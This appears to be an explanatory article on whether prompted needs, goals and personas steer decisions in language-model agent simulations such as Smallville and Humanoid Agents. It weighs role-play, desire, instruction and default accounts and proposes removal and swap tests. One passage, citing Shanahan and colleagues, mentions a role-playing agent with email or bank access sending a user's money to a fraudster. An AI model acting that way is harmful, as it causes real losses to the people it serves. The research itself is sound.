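# Prompted needs, goals and personas in language-model agent simulations, and whether they steer decisions

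## How needs, goals and personas are written into a simulated agent

An agent simulation is a program in which language models repeatedly choose actions for characters in a simulated world, such as going to work or talking to each other. Researchers build these simulations to populate games, to try out the design of an online platform before real people use it, and to test theories from social science. Many simulations also give the characters motives by telling the model, for example, that a character is hungry, loves to help people, or wants to be mayor. A *prompted drive* is a need, goal or motive that exists for the agent only as text in its prompt (the text that the model receives) or in its stored memory. A *persona* is a lasting description of who the agent is, including its name, history, occupation, traits and tastes.

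Writing a drive into a simulated agent takes only one sentence, but it is harder to find out whether that sentence affects the agent's decisions. A model can write fluently about a character's hunger without ever having the character look for food. Telling whether a drive affects decisions or only the character's description requires some knowledge of how and when the text reaches the model.

### What the model receives

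A language model has no memory of its own between calls, so each call starts from whatever text the program sends. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer sends the full conversation history with every request. A beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the text of the conversation. The developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand and submit them as part of the history.

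Hunger cannot build up inside the model between noon and one o'clock. If the program inserts "she is hungry" at noon and omits it at one, the only trace of the hunger is whatever other stored text records, such as a lunch plan made at noon. The effect of any prompted drive therefore depends on which calls include it and what those calls ask the model to produce. A drive that appears only when the program requests dialogue can change the dialogue directly, but it can affect the character's movements only if the program saves that dialogue and includes it in a later prompt.

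### One decision in Smallville

The method goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a small town called Smallville. Its 25 characters ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that newer models have long surpassed. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) turned from invented townspeople to real individuals, and Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes agents based on interviews with them. Smallville is still the clearest example of how a program handles a drive, because the 2023 paper prints many of its prompts. Park, Morris and colleagues use verbs such as "decide" as shorthand when describing agents, and do not mean to imply human-like agency.

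Take one small decision. Eddy Lin, a music student, leaves his desk one afternoon and walks in the garden.

The text that led to that walk starts with a *seed description*, the persona text an agent has before the simulation begins. The researchers wrote one paragraph for each character. The paragraph for Eddy's father, John, describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, looks for ways to make getting medication easier for customers, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph at semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory.

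These phrases are the first entries in the *memory stream*, the stored list of the agent's observations, plans and reflections. Each entry holds a sentence, the time of its creation and the time of its last use. As the simulation runs, the program adds what the character does and what it perceives nearby, down to an empty refrigerator. The list soon outgrew what the 2023 model could take in at once, so the program had to select from it for each prompt. It scored every memory with a sum:

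score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a full day keeps about 89 per cent of its recency value. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the two texts). The program then rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, weights them equally, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until the space runs out.

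A drive stored as a memory must score high enough to be retrieved each time. In an example with invented numbers, a café owner's intention to hold a party scores 0.5 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.9 for relevance while she chats with a customer about the weekend. Its total of 2.1 is well above the 1.2 for a fresh but trivial sight of the refrigerator. When the talk turns to a chemistry exam, the intention's relevance drops to 0.1 and its total to 1.3, and it may not reach the model. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which favours motives that have come up lately.

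Two or three times a day, the program reviews the memory stream in a step called *reflection*. Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. The program shows the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for insights that cite the supporting records, and stores the insights as new memories. For example, the model inferred from notes about reading and library visits that Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is dedicated to his research. This insight can steer later prompts as well as any seed phrase written by a researcher.

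The model next writes a *day plan* for each agent, using a short summary of the agent and an account of the previous day. The program refreshes the summary at intervals. It combines the agent's name, age and traits with three passages that the model writes from retrieved memories, covering core characteristics, current occupation, and feelings about recent progress in life. Eddy's summary describes him as a friendly, outgoing and hospitable student who is excited about a composition he is working on for class and wants to spend more hours on it. The model first drafts the day in five to eight blocks, which for Eddy include composing from one to five. In further calls, it splits the blocks into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. At this level of detail, Eddy's schedule includes a short walk around the workspace at 4:05.

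The *action* takes another set of calls to the model. The program gives the model Eddy's summary, his current place and the areas he knows, and prompts it to choose where he should go. The model picks the family house, then the garden, and an ordinary path-finding routine moves the figure. At each time step, the program also prompts the model to decide whether a new observation should interrupt the plan. When John sees his son outside, this check leads him to ask about the composition.

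The sentence in Eddy's summary that most resembles a drive is his wish for more hours to compose. The model probably wrote it during the run, since it fits the passage on recent progress. The summary also describes him as a music student with an assignment. Park and colleagues show that Eddy's plan included four hours of composing when the sentence was in the prompt, but they show no second plan made without it, so the assignment alone might have produced the same plan.

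Agents needed plans as well as motives to behave coherently over time. When the researchers gave the model only Klaus's background and the time of day, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, then again at 12:30 and 1:00.

### Four ways of writing a drive

The simplest form is a **fixed trait**, a word or two such as "hospitable". In Smallville, the program copies traits straight into the agent summary, so they bypass retrieval and appear in the prompts for the day plan, reactions, dialogue and choice of place. They carry little information, however. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that breaks down the architecture, prints the description of Isabella Rodriguez, who owns the town's café. Her three innate traits are the same three words as those of Eddy, a music student, so whatever makes their days differ has to come from other lines of the text.

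A **goal sentence** states what the agent intends to bring about. In Smallville, it usually starts as a seed memory and reaches a prompt only if it is retrieved. The tutorial's version also has a field for the agent's current state, which goes directly into the day-plan prompt. A user can also add a goal partway through the simulation by speaking to the agent as its "inner voice". When a user told John Lin this way that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the local election, he entered the race and told his wife and son. Unlike a trait, a goal sentence often names an act, a time and a place, so the planning call mostly just copies them into the schedule.

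A **need value** is a number that the program keeps for a need such as hunger and turns into words when it prompts the model. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) added five of these to the Smallville design: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each runs from 0 to 10 and moves up and down during the day according to a rule. At 3 the agent is "slightly hungry", at 2 "hungry", at 1 "very hungry" and at 0 "extremely hungry". The model receives only the phrase, not the scale. Once the day plan exists, the program gives the model the agent's state and the rest of its schedule, and asks whether and how the plan should change. A very hungry agent whose next meal is three hours off might take a snack. The phrase can also enter the prompts that settle whether and how to converse. Above 3 the need counts as met, so the model receives no phrase for it and the need triggers no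 revision of the plan, whether fullness is 4 or 10.

The fourth form, the **persona file**, is used by current software agents that do tasks such as installing tools and fixing bugs on a real computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users host themselves, keeps its persona in a text file named SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the group's own installations, where the file sets out personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. A second agent system also uses a SOUL.md file, which the program inserts word for word at the top of the prompt and keeps apart from memory, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. Lines in such a file don't have to compete for retrieval, as Smallville memories do. The persona can still change, since users can ask the agent to update it, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*.

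The makers of these persona files expect them to affect how an agent speaks more than what it does. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* reserves SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, puts operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md, and warns against "a giant wall of vibes with no behavioral effect". This is a developer's advice, not backed by measurements, but it acknowledges that persona text can fill a prompt without changing behaviour.

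### The Valentine's Day party

The best-known result from Smallville began with a sentence giving Isabella the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe on 14 February, from five to seven in the evening. The researchers also wrote into the description of Maria Lopez, a regular customer and close friend of Isabella's, that she has a crush on Klaus. The paper's abstract mentions only the party idea as the users' contribution, but its account of the event also lists the crush.

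The program and the model produced the rest. Isabella invited friends and customers when she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria agreed to help, and that night asked Klaus to come with her. By the end of the two simulated days, 12 agents besides Isabella knew of the party. The researchers traced each case to a conversation in the agent's memory stream, so no agent had made up what it knew. Five of the 12, including Maria and Klaus, came to the café at the right time.

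Seven agents did not attend the party. In interviews, three of them cited conflicting commitments. Rajiv Patel, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show, for example. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to go. Agents could also retrieve some relevant memories and miss others. When asked about the party, Tom Moreno was unsure whether there was one, but remembered that he meant to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella there.

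In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, first author Joon Sung Park says the team designed nothing "at a societal level". This is true of the invitations and the guest list, since nobody scripted who would tell whom. But the researchers wrote in more than one wish. They fixed the host, the place and the hours, gave the host a workplace where she meets customers all day, and gave one guest a reason to bring another. Isabella's description in the tutorial also says that she loves to make people feel welcome. Her goal, trait and occupation all favoured a party, so we can't tell from a single run how much each contributed.

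### What a drive can change

The party shows that "the drive worked" is too coarse a finding, because a drive can act at four levels and an effect at one does not guarantee an effect at the next.

| Level | What to look for | Example from Smallville |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Tone and self-description | Isabella calls herself very interested in literature |
| Stated intention | What the agent says it will or would like to do | Four absent guests express interest in the party |
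| Chosen action | The move that the program records | Five guests go to the café at five |
| Result in the world | The state of affairs afterwards | The party takes place; 13 agents know of it, where one did before |

*Steering a decision* means changing which action the agent chooses, as recorded by the simulated world. Actions can be hard to separate from wording, because in Smallville an action begins as a sentence. The model writes that Isabella is making espresso, but nothing happens in the town until the program sets her position on the map and switches the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Speech can also count as action. An invitation gives another agent a new memory, and the program records whom Isabella chooses to approach.

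The result of an agent's drive also depends on other agents. Whether Isabella's intention filled the café depended on the memory streams and day plans of 12 other agents, seven of whom did not come. Counting only the guests would understate the sentence's effect on Isabella, who invited people and decorated the room regardless of turnout.

Other agents suggested additions to Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely refused, although the ideas did not suit her description, and she later claimed an interest in literature as her own. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests and tends to make it agreeable. If they are right, an agent's behavior depends on habits from the model's training as well as its persona, and an agent that gives in may be showing those habits rather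 than any trait in its description.

### Removal tests and swap tests

One way to test whether a drive affects behaviour is a *removal test*, or ablation, which runs the same system without one component and compares the results. Panaversity's *Customize Your Employee's Brain*, a course for OpenClaw users, teaches an informal version, in which users ask of each line in the agent's files whether the agent would behave differently without it. *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* removes layers of polarising identity from the personas of simulated social media users. After some of these removals, the agents began to form ties across party lines, even though their political identification stayed in the text. Forming a tie is a recorded action, so this persona text affected more than the agents' tone.

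A *swap test* replaces one drive, goal or persona with another and keeps everything else the same. This avoids a problem with removing the text, which also shortens the prompt and may leave a gap where a motive would normally appear. If a curious agent and a cautious one behave differently, the two texts have different effects, but the test does not show how either agent would differ from one with no such text.

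We would learn little from removing Isabella's intention to hold the party, since hardly anyone would expect a party at that café and hour without it. A better test would be to delete the phrase about Maria's crush, run the two days again, and see whether she still invites Klaus. Giving the party intention to a withdrawn character with the same café could separate the effect of the goal from that of a hospitable temperament. Park and colleagues report neither comparison. Their removal study took away parts of the architecture, such as reflection and planning, and had people rank interview answers for believability, which concerns wording and stated intention.

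The researchers let all versions answer from the memories of one full run for practical reasons. Simulating two days with 25 agents took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Separate runs also diverge, because one altered conversation changes what both speakers remember and everything they plan from it. Testing how a sentence in the prompt affects actions, however, requires new runs, and enough of them to distinguish its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

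An experimenter who wants to remove a motive cleanly has to do so before the first time step. By the second day the motive has been copied into plans, reflections and other characters' memories, and deleting the original phrase leaves those copies in place.

An agent may act as if it has a need even when its prompt doesn't mention one. The Smallville architecture stores no hunger value, but its characters still cook breakfast and go to lunch because the model learned from human writing what people do at those hours. Removing a need from the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge, so a removal test measures only what the written need adds to it.

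## Theories of what a written drive does to the agent

A removal test can give the same result for different reasons. Suppose Mara, a character in a simulated town, repairs bicycles. At ten in the morning, her prompt includes the sentence "Mara is very hungry and wants to eat". The program gives the model a fixed list of actions: continue the repair, eat the bread on the shelf, chat with a neighbour or take a nap. The model chooses to eat the bread.

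The model may have continued the story of a hungry person the way such stories usually go (the role-play account). The stored sentence may function as a desire, guiding Mara towards whatever gets her food (the functional-desire account). The model may have taken the sentence as an order to eat (the instruction account). Or Mara might have eaten anyway, with the sentence affecting only what she said about it (the default account).

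### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from what a language model computes. Given a text of n words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words), the model assigns a probability to every possible next word:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

The program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text opens with a description of a character and the model has learned well from human writing, the most likely continuation fits that character. On this account, the hunger sentence makes "eat the bread" more probable because hungry people in novels, scripts and biographies tend to eat.

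Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because its role isn't fixed in advance. Following a 2022 forum post by the writer Janus, they call the model together with its sampling program a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, and each new word rules some out.

Their illustration is the game of 20 questions, with the model as the player who thinks of an object. The model never picks an object at the start. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the human gives up and the model names an object, regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits. Mara's hunger would be indefinite in the same way. If the prompt doesn't settle whether she would miss a customer's deadline to get a piece of bread, she may miss it in some runs and meet it in others.

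This account lets a researcher say that Mara wants bread without saying that the model wants anything. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, and a character appears to have them only to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. Their paper is about base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the account fits models trained further with reinforcement learning, where the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Smallville ran on a model trained this way, so applying the account to its characters extends it beyond the base models the paper discusses.

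The roleplay account is also loose. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use "roleplay" in different and potentially contradictory ways, and they sort the versions applied to deception. With prompted drives, almost anything Mara does can pass as what such a character would do. Eating fits a hungry woman, but so does working on, if she takes pride in her work. The account makes a testable prediction only if someone says beforehand what the character would do. An experimenter could, for example, show the prompt to human readers and record their guesses before running the model.

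### A stored sentence as a desire

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory and the ability to plan. Their main example is the Smallville characters. In their view, the best candidate for an agent's desire for some outcome P is a sentence in its memory stream of the form "You desire that P".

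They reach this view by going through the main theories of desire and asking what each requires:

- On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Mara qualifies if she goes to the shelf when her memory places the bread there, and to the bakery when her memory records an empty shelf.
- Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tie desire to interpretation. Mara wants food if treating her as someone who wants food makes good sense of her behaviour.
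- Jerry Fodor requires internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. English sentences in a memory file have meaning, and the program uses them to produce the agent's plans.

Under some theories of desire, language agents may not have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a theory might exclude them if it defines desire by the way human minds in particular work. A theory that defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure would also exclude them if they can't be conscious.

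The favourable theories all emphasise flexibility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a desire for coffee, to a first approximation, as a state that causes whatever behaviour the subject believes will get them coffee. If the hunger sentence only ever led Mara to the shelf, its effect would look more like a reflex than a desire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets a similar standard, under which internal representations don't amount to beliefs and desires without robust dispositions to act.

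Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's evidence for flexibility is the Valentine's Day party, but it is weaker than they suggest. They write that the host met and invited every resident of Smallville, but only about half the town had heard of the party by the end of the simulation. They also treat her use of guests' suggestions as part of a disposition to make the party succeed, though Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made the model agreeable.

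When a model call is made and the program fails to retrieve the sentence describing a drive, the agent still has that sentence stored but is temporarily not disposed to act on it. This fits Fodor's theory better than Stalnaker's.

### Objections to calling it a desire

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Butlin agrees that Smallville characters are agents and represent their goals, but he denies that representing a goal amounts to desiring it.

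His argument uses Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who is in a state that, together with his beliefs, makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He sees no point in doing so, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Most people would hesitate to say that Radioman has any reason to turn on radios. If they are right to hesitate, a state can combine with beliefs to produce goal-directed action without being a desire.

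Butlin adds two conditions. The agent must select its actions by practical reasoning, a process that can succeed or fail at finding actions that serve its objectives. It must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People meet the second condition partly because frustration leads them to give up conflicting desires. According to the slides, Smallville characters don't meet it because their designers fix their goals, and reflection works on memories rather than goals.

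That description is too strict for Smallville, where during the run the model probably wrote Eddy Lin's wish for more hours to compose. But nothing in the architecture checks a new wish against the old ones and drops whichever fits worse, so Butlin's verdict probably stands. Another worry, raised in the slides, is that Butlin tailored the coherence condition to exclude machines. But Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, which is a reason for the condition that doesn't start from language agents.

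Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to cases like Radioman by suggesting that an agent might be attracted to an action when it reaches that action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and merely disposed to perform it when the action comes from a compulsion or habit. On that view, Mara's hunger attracts her to eating if the planning step works out how to get food, but not if the word "hungry" just triggers the word "eat".

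Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that a careful look at the behaviour and architecture of language agents raises doubts about whether they have the relevant sort of beliefs and desires. Another reply, *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025), denies that the leading theories of wellbeing imply that current systems have any. That reply concerns wellbeing rather than desire, so even if it succeeds, a stored sentence could still guide Mara's actions.

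### An order in disguise

Developers train chat models to follow requests, so when a user writes that Mara is hungry and then asks for her next action, the model may treat her hunger as a hint about the answer the user wants. A human volunteer given the same page might also tick "eat the bread" for that reason, without thinking about Mara.

The instruction account is an explanation that experimenters have to rule out more than a worked-out theory. It requires only that the written drive affect the model's output as a request would, not that the model obey in the full human sense. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models genuinely comply with our instructions, and points out that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something. The instruction account can leave that question open.

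How much the account explains depends on how broadly one reads "instruction". On a narrow reading, the model matches the verb "eat" in the prompt to "eat the bread" in the list of actions. Wang, Lester and Srivastava report consistent shifts, which they call *behavioural anchors*, and trace them to persona wording that names an available action. This fits the narrow reading. On a broad reading, the sentence in the prompt sets an objective and the model looks for ways to achieve it.

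Read broadly, the instruction account is hard to distinguish from functional desire. Butlin's practical-reasoning condition depends on whether the model has learned in training to produce outputs that serve a goal when the input specifies one. A model that had learned this would be both following an instruction and reasoning about means. The predictions below use the narrow reading because the instruction account is a distinct alternative only on that reading.

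### The model's default

The fourth explanation is that the situation and the model's training produce the action, and the drive text only changes how the agent explains it. Smallville characters went to lunch without a stored hunger level. A dull repair, a loaf within reach and a human habit of mid-morning snacks might be enough to make Mara eat at ten. Adding the hunger sentence to her prompt would then only change her stated reason from needing a break to being starving.

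The literature on role-play gives this idea some support. Keeling and Street (2026) observe in *What's it like to be a chat?* that a model may have a "default" character, especially after fine-tuning. If that character persists under every persona, a friendly baker and a surly mechanic could make much the same choices while speaking differently.

The default account is the easiest of the four to refute for any particular choice, since it is enough to show that Mara's recorded actions reliably differ with and without the sentence. But the account could be true of her lunch and not her mid-morning snack, so it is best to treat it as a claim about particular decisions rather than about prompted drives in general.

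### What each account predicts

An experimenter can change Mara's situation in five ways and keep everything else the same. The predictions in the table are derived from the accounts above.

| Change | Role-play | Functional desire | Instruction | Model default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the hunger sentence | Eats less often at ten, still has lunch | Eats less often at ten, unless the wish survives in a plan or memory | Eats less often at ten | Eats as often, gives another reason |
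| Swap it for "Mara is very tired and wants to nap" | Naps more | Naps more | Naps more | Acts as before, talks about tiredness |
| Reword it as "Mara's stomach has been empty since yesterday" | Still eats | Still eats, if the model infers the same goal | Eats less often | Eats as often as before |
| Move her to a market where she trades spare parts | Does what hungry people do in such scenes | Trades towards food, even indirectly | Little change unless an option names eating | Trades as she would without the sentence |
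| Make eating cost a day's pay | Depends on whether she is prudent or reckless | Eats less as the price rises, but pays more when hungrier | Eats at any price, unless another instruction forbids it | Responds to the price the same way with or without the sentence |

The first two rows show why a single removal test can't decide between the accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara eats at ten o'clock in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 15 of 100 without it. The effect of the sentence is the difference between the two rates:

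P(eat | sentence) − P(eat | no sentence) = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65

This result rules out the default account for that choice, but the role-play, functional desire and instruction accounts all predicted a drop. The swap test doesn't rule out any of these three either.

A result close to zero is even less informative. If the experimenter runs the test at noon, Mara might eat in 96 of 100 runs with the sentence and 94 without it. This result fits the other accounts as well as the default account, because a mechanic with bread on her shelf eats at noon whether or not the prompt describes her as hungry. If she already eats in 94 runs, the sentence could add at most six. A removal test is informative only where the agent would often do something else without the drive.

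Rewording the sentence about Mara's hunger distinguishes the instruction account from the role-play and functional-desire accounts, provided the new sentence conveys as much hunger as the old one. If it sounds milder, Mara may eat less for that reason alone. Models' answers can also change with details that shouldn't matter, and in one experiment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), they were generally not consistent across perturbations. An experimenter should therefore try several rewordings and check with human readers that they express the same degree of need.

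The market gives a harder test of flexibility. Suppose that no option on the list mentions food, but Mara can trade a bicycle bell for a token, and her memory records that the baker accepts tokens. A model that only matches verbs would have no reason to choose the trade. If Mara reliably makes the trade when she is hungry and not otherwise, the sentence about her hunger is guiding a step it doesn't mention.

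Taking the token would still not distinguish functional desire from role-play, since a well-played hungry character would take it too. Raising the price of food doesn't easily distinguish them either, because a prudent character would weigh a day's pay against her hunger, as would an agent that desires both food and money.

One way to distinguish role-play from functional desire would be to change the story's genre while keeping the available choices the same. The prompt could present Mara's morning as an episode of a farce in which hungry people never manage to reach their food. If the model is role-playing, Mara should eat less often, because the story calls for it. If a desire for food guides her, the genre should matter little while the bread is still on the shelf. This test is not decisive, because a defender of functional desire could say that the new genre changed the model's beliefs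 about what would happen if she reached for the bread.

For many experiments, the role-play and functional-desire accounts predict the same result but describe it differently, so a positive removal test is not evidence for one over the other.

### Steering without a desire

An action that the model produces as role-play still affects the simulation. When the model, playing a hungry mechanic named Mara, outputs "eat the bread", the program removes the loaf from the shelf. A neighbour who comes by later finds the shelf empty and may set off for the bakery. If Mara would have left the loaf alone without the sentence in the prompt saying she was hungry, that sentence steered her decision, even if the model was only continuing a story.

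Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about agents that can send email or use a bank account. It is little comfort to a user who has sent real money to a fraudster that the agent was only playing a role. They conclude that where role-play affects the world, the difference between an agent that role-plays acting for itself and one that really does "starts to look a little moot".

Steering can therefore occur without desire, as it would if Butlin is right about Radioman. If a stored sentence is enough for a desire, as some theories hold, Mara could also have a desire that makes no difference at noon because she was going to eat anyway. A removal test measures only steering. Whether the agent also has a desire depends on which theory of desire is correct, and on facts about the model that we can't learn by counting eaten loaves.

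Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves accept a limit on which things can have desires. They suggest that a fictional character doesn't want anything, even if the novelist works out its actions from a list of beliefs and desires, and that a marionette doesn't either, even if the puppeteer gives it very complex behaviour. In their view, this is because the explanation of everything the character or marionette does involves someone else's thoughts about that very behaviour.

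Mara could fall on either side of this line. If the experimenter wrote "wants to eat" so that she would eat, and she did, she looks much like a marionette. If she traded a bell for a token that the experimenter had never thought about, she doesn't look like the experimenter's marionette. The model might still control her, as a novelist controls a character. But the role-play account supports its rival here, because if the simulator has no beliefs, as Shanahan and colleagues hold, Mara's actions can't result from its thoughts about her.

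Philosophers also disagree about whether a lasting character exists to have the desire. Jonathan Birch holds that the persistent companion in a chat is an illusion, because computers in different cities may process successive replies and only the transcript connects them. He compares this to a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment, each of whom has full notes from the last but is still a different person. Keeling and Street argue against his view.

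Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model, unlike two doctors, respond to the same text in the same way. They also place the character in the exchange between user and model rather than inside any one machine, and treat it as a pattern that an observer needs to predict the conversation. Their argument relies on a human user who helps create the character, and a simulated town may have no such user. The transcript that Birch considers too thin is enough for steering, because the program stores Mara's hunger as text and carries it from one call to the next.

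David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously describes models as quasi-agents with *quasi-desires*, a term that leaves open whether the desires are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, although it seems to differ from a modern model in more than degree. The objection counts against quasi-desire as an account of minds, but the word is harmless in an experiment as long as the researcher also reports how flexibly the agent pursues its goal.

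None of the predictions in the table depends on whether Mara feels her hunger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent could have desires and wellbeing without conscious experience. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that welfare should still require consciousness.

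## Raising and lowering a stated need

A removal test compares a prompt that mentions a need with one that doesn't, while a graded test keeps the need in the prompt and changes its strength. If Mara, the bicycle mechanic, drops her repair as readily when she is "slightly hungry" as when she is "extremely hungry", the model may be reacting only to the word "hungry". If she finishes the wheel first only when the hunger is slight, the stated degree of hunger is affecting the model's decision.

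Researchers have varied the strength of a drive in two settings. In simulated towns, a program keeps a value for each need and describes these values to the model as the day goes on. In one-question games, the prompt attaches a stated amount of pain or pleasure to one of the options. Simulated towns are closer to how people use prompted drives, but researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times, with little doubt about what the model chose.

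### A hungry agent changes its plan

Humanoid Agents, Wang and colleagues' extension of the Smallville design, puts a need into the prompt only when its value is 3 or lower on a scale of 0 to 10. Low fullness makes an agent hungry, low fun makes it bored, low health makes it unwell, low social contact makes it lonely, and low energy makes it tired.

Suppose John Lin, the pharmacist, starts his day at 6:00 with a fullness of 0. The details of his morning are invented, but the calls follow the published design. The program turns the 0 into "extremely hungry" and sends the phrase to the model with John's plan for the rest of the day. It asks the model to say in one sentence whether he should change the plan and, if so, how. The model might answer that he should have a large breakfast before he opens the pharmacy. Another call uses that sentence and the old plan to produce a new schedule.

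John eats from 6:00 to 6:15. The program then asks the model whether this activity involves "eating food". If the model says yes, the program adds one point to his fullness, and John is now "very hungry". Another 15 minutes of eating makes him "hungry", and a third 15 minutes makes him "slightly hungry". After the fourth, his fullness is 4 and his prompts no longer mention hunger. The program adds one point per activity, whether John eats a slice of toast or a cooked breakfast. If he leaves for work after the first 15 minutes, later prompts still describe him as very hungry.

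When an activity doesn't satisfy a need, the need's value has a set chance of falling by a point. On average, fullness and health lose one point in five hours, fun and social contact lose four, and energy loses five. Wang and colleagues chose these rates based on how often the agents' activities satisfied each need, so that the needs would influence behaviour adequately.

### Starting the day at zero

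To measure the effect of each need, Wang and colleagues simulated eight characters in three worlds. Two were John Lin and his son Eddy, and the other six came from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. In the test condition, one need started the day at zero. In the normal condition, energy started at 10 and the other four needs at 5. They compared how much of an 18-hour day each character spent on activities that satisfy the need between the two conditions.

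| Need set to zero | Normal start | Hours on it in a normal day | Mean change in time | Lowest and highest character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 2.75 | +156% | +53% to +240% |
| Energy | 10 | 5.75 | +56% | −39% to +153% |
| Fullness | 5 | 2.75 | +35% | −45% to +112% |
| Social contact | 5 | 8.75 | +12% | −15% to +34% |
| Fun | 5 | 11 | −9% | −26% to +12% |

Unwell agents typically looked for medical support, tired ones rested and hungry ones sought food. Wang and colleagues connect the ranking to Abraham Maslow's theory that people meet physiological and safety needs before others. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the bottom two rows, which is that characters already spend so much of a normal day on company and enjoyment that a shortage of either soon disappears.

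The second explanation affects how to read the percentages. An increase of 35 per cent on 2.75 hours of eating is roughly one hour, and so is 12 per cent on 8.75 hours of company. These conversions are rough because an average of eight percentages is not the percentage change in the average. Hunger and loneliness therefore added about the same amount of time, and hunger's effect looks three times as large only because meals take up less of a normal day. An hour is also about what one would expect from how the program tracks needs, since an agent needs four satisfying quarter-hours to get from 0 to 4.

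Energy isn't comparable with the other needs, because setting it to zero takes away ten points, compared with five for any other need. It also drains at about a point an hour, so a tired character who rests is soon tired again.

The characters responded very differently. When they started the day extremely hungry, Sheldon Cooper more than doubled the time he spent eating, Leonard Hofstadter and Penny ate for exactly as long as on a normal day, and Rachel Greene ate for 45 per cent less time. If we treat the eight characters as independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean change in eating time runs from about −6 to +75 per cent. This interval includes zero, as do those for social contact and fun. The intervals for health (+87 to +225 per cent) and energy (+6 to +107 per cent) do not.

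Even these intervals are too narrow, because the eight characters live in the same world and affect each other's days, so they are not independent cases. Wang and colleagues also report no repeated runs and no significance tests. Without a second normal day for Rachel, nobody can say whether her 45 per cent drop in eating is a response to the prompt or ordinary variation between days. The simulation's start time may also have hidden some of the effect, because at six in the morning most characters would have breakfast soon anyway.

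Characters in the normal condition can also develop needs. A character who starts with 5 points of social contact and sees nobody will on average drop to 3 by half past eight, and from then on the prompt describes the character as slightly lonely. The experiment therefore compares a need stated from the start with one that may be stated later, so it probably understates the phrase's effect relative to a prompt that never includes it.

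Another feature of the program probably exaggerates the effect. An unmet need triggers the question about the plan, so a character with zero fullness is described as "extremely hungry" and also gets an extra question about revising the day, with hunger given as the reason. On the instruction account, that question strongly hints at the answer. A fairer control would put the same question at 6:00 to a character with a fullness of 5 and count how often the model rewrites the day when nothing is wrong.

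### What counts as looking after one's health

The health result is by far the largest, and the bookkeeping doesn't explain it. Healthy activity rose 156 per cent from 2.75 hours, which is more than four extra hours a day. One hour would have been enough to remove the phrase, and health then falls by only one point in five hours. The unwell characters may have rearranged the whole day around their illness, but the size of the increase also depends on who decides that an activity was good for a character's health.

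In this system, a model judge (a language model that labels or scores the behaviour of simulated agents) decides whether an activity meets a need. It answers the same yes-or-no question used for John's breakfast, with a different ending for each need. For health, the question is whether the activity involves "doing something that improves their own physical health". Wang and colleagues had three volunteers answer these questions for all 144 activities in one simulated day of the Lin family, and compared the volunteers' majority vote with the model's labels.

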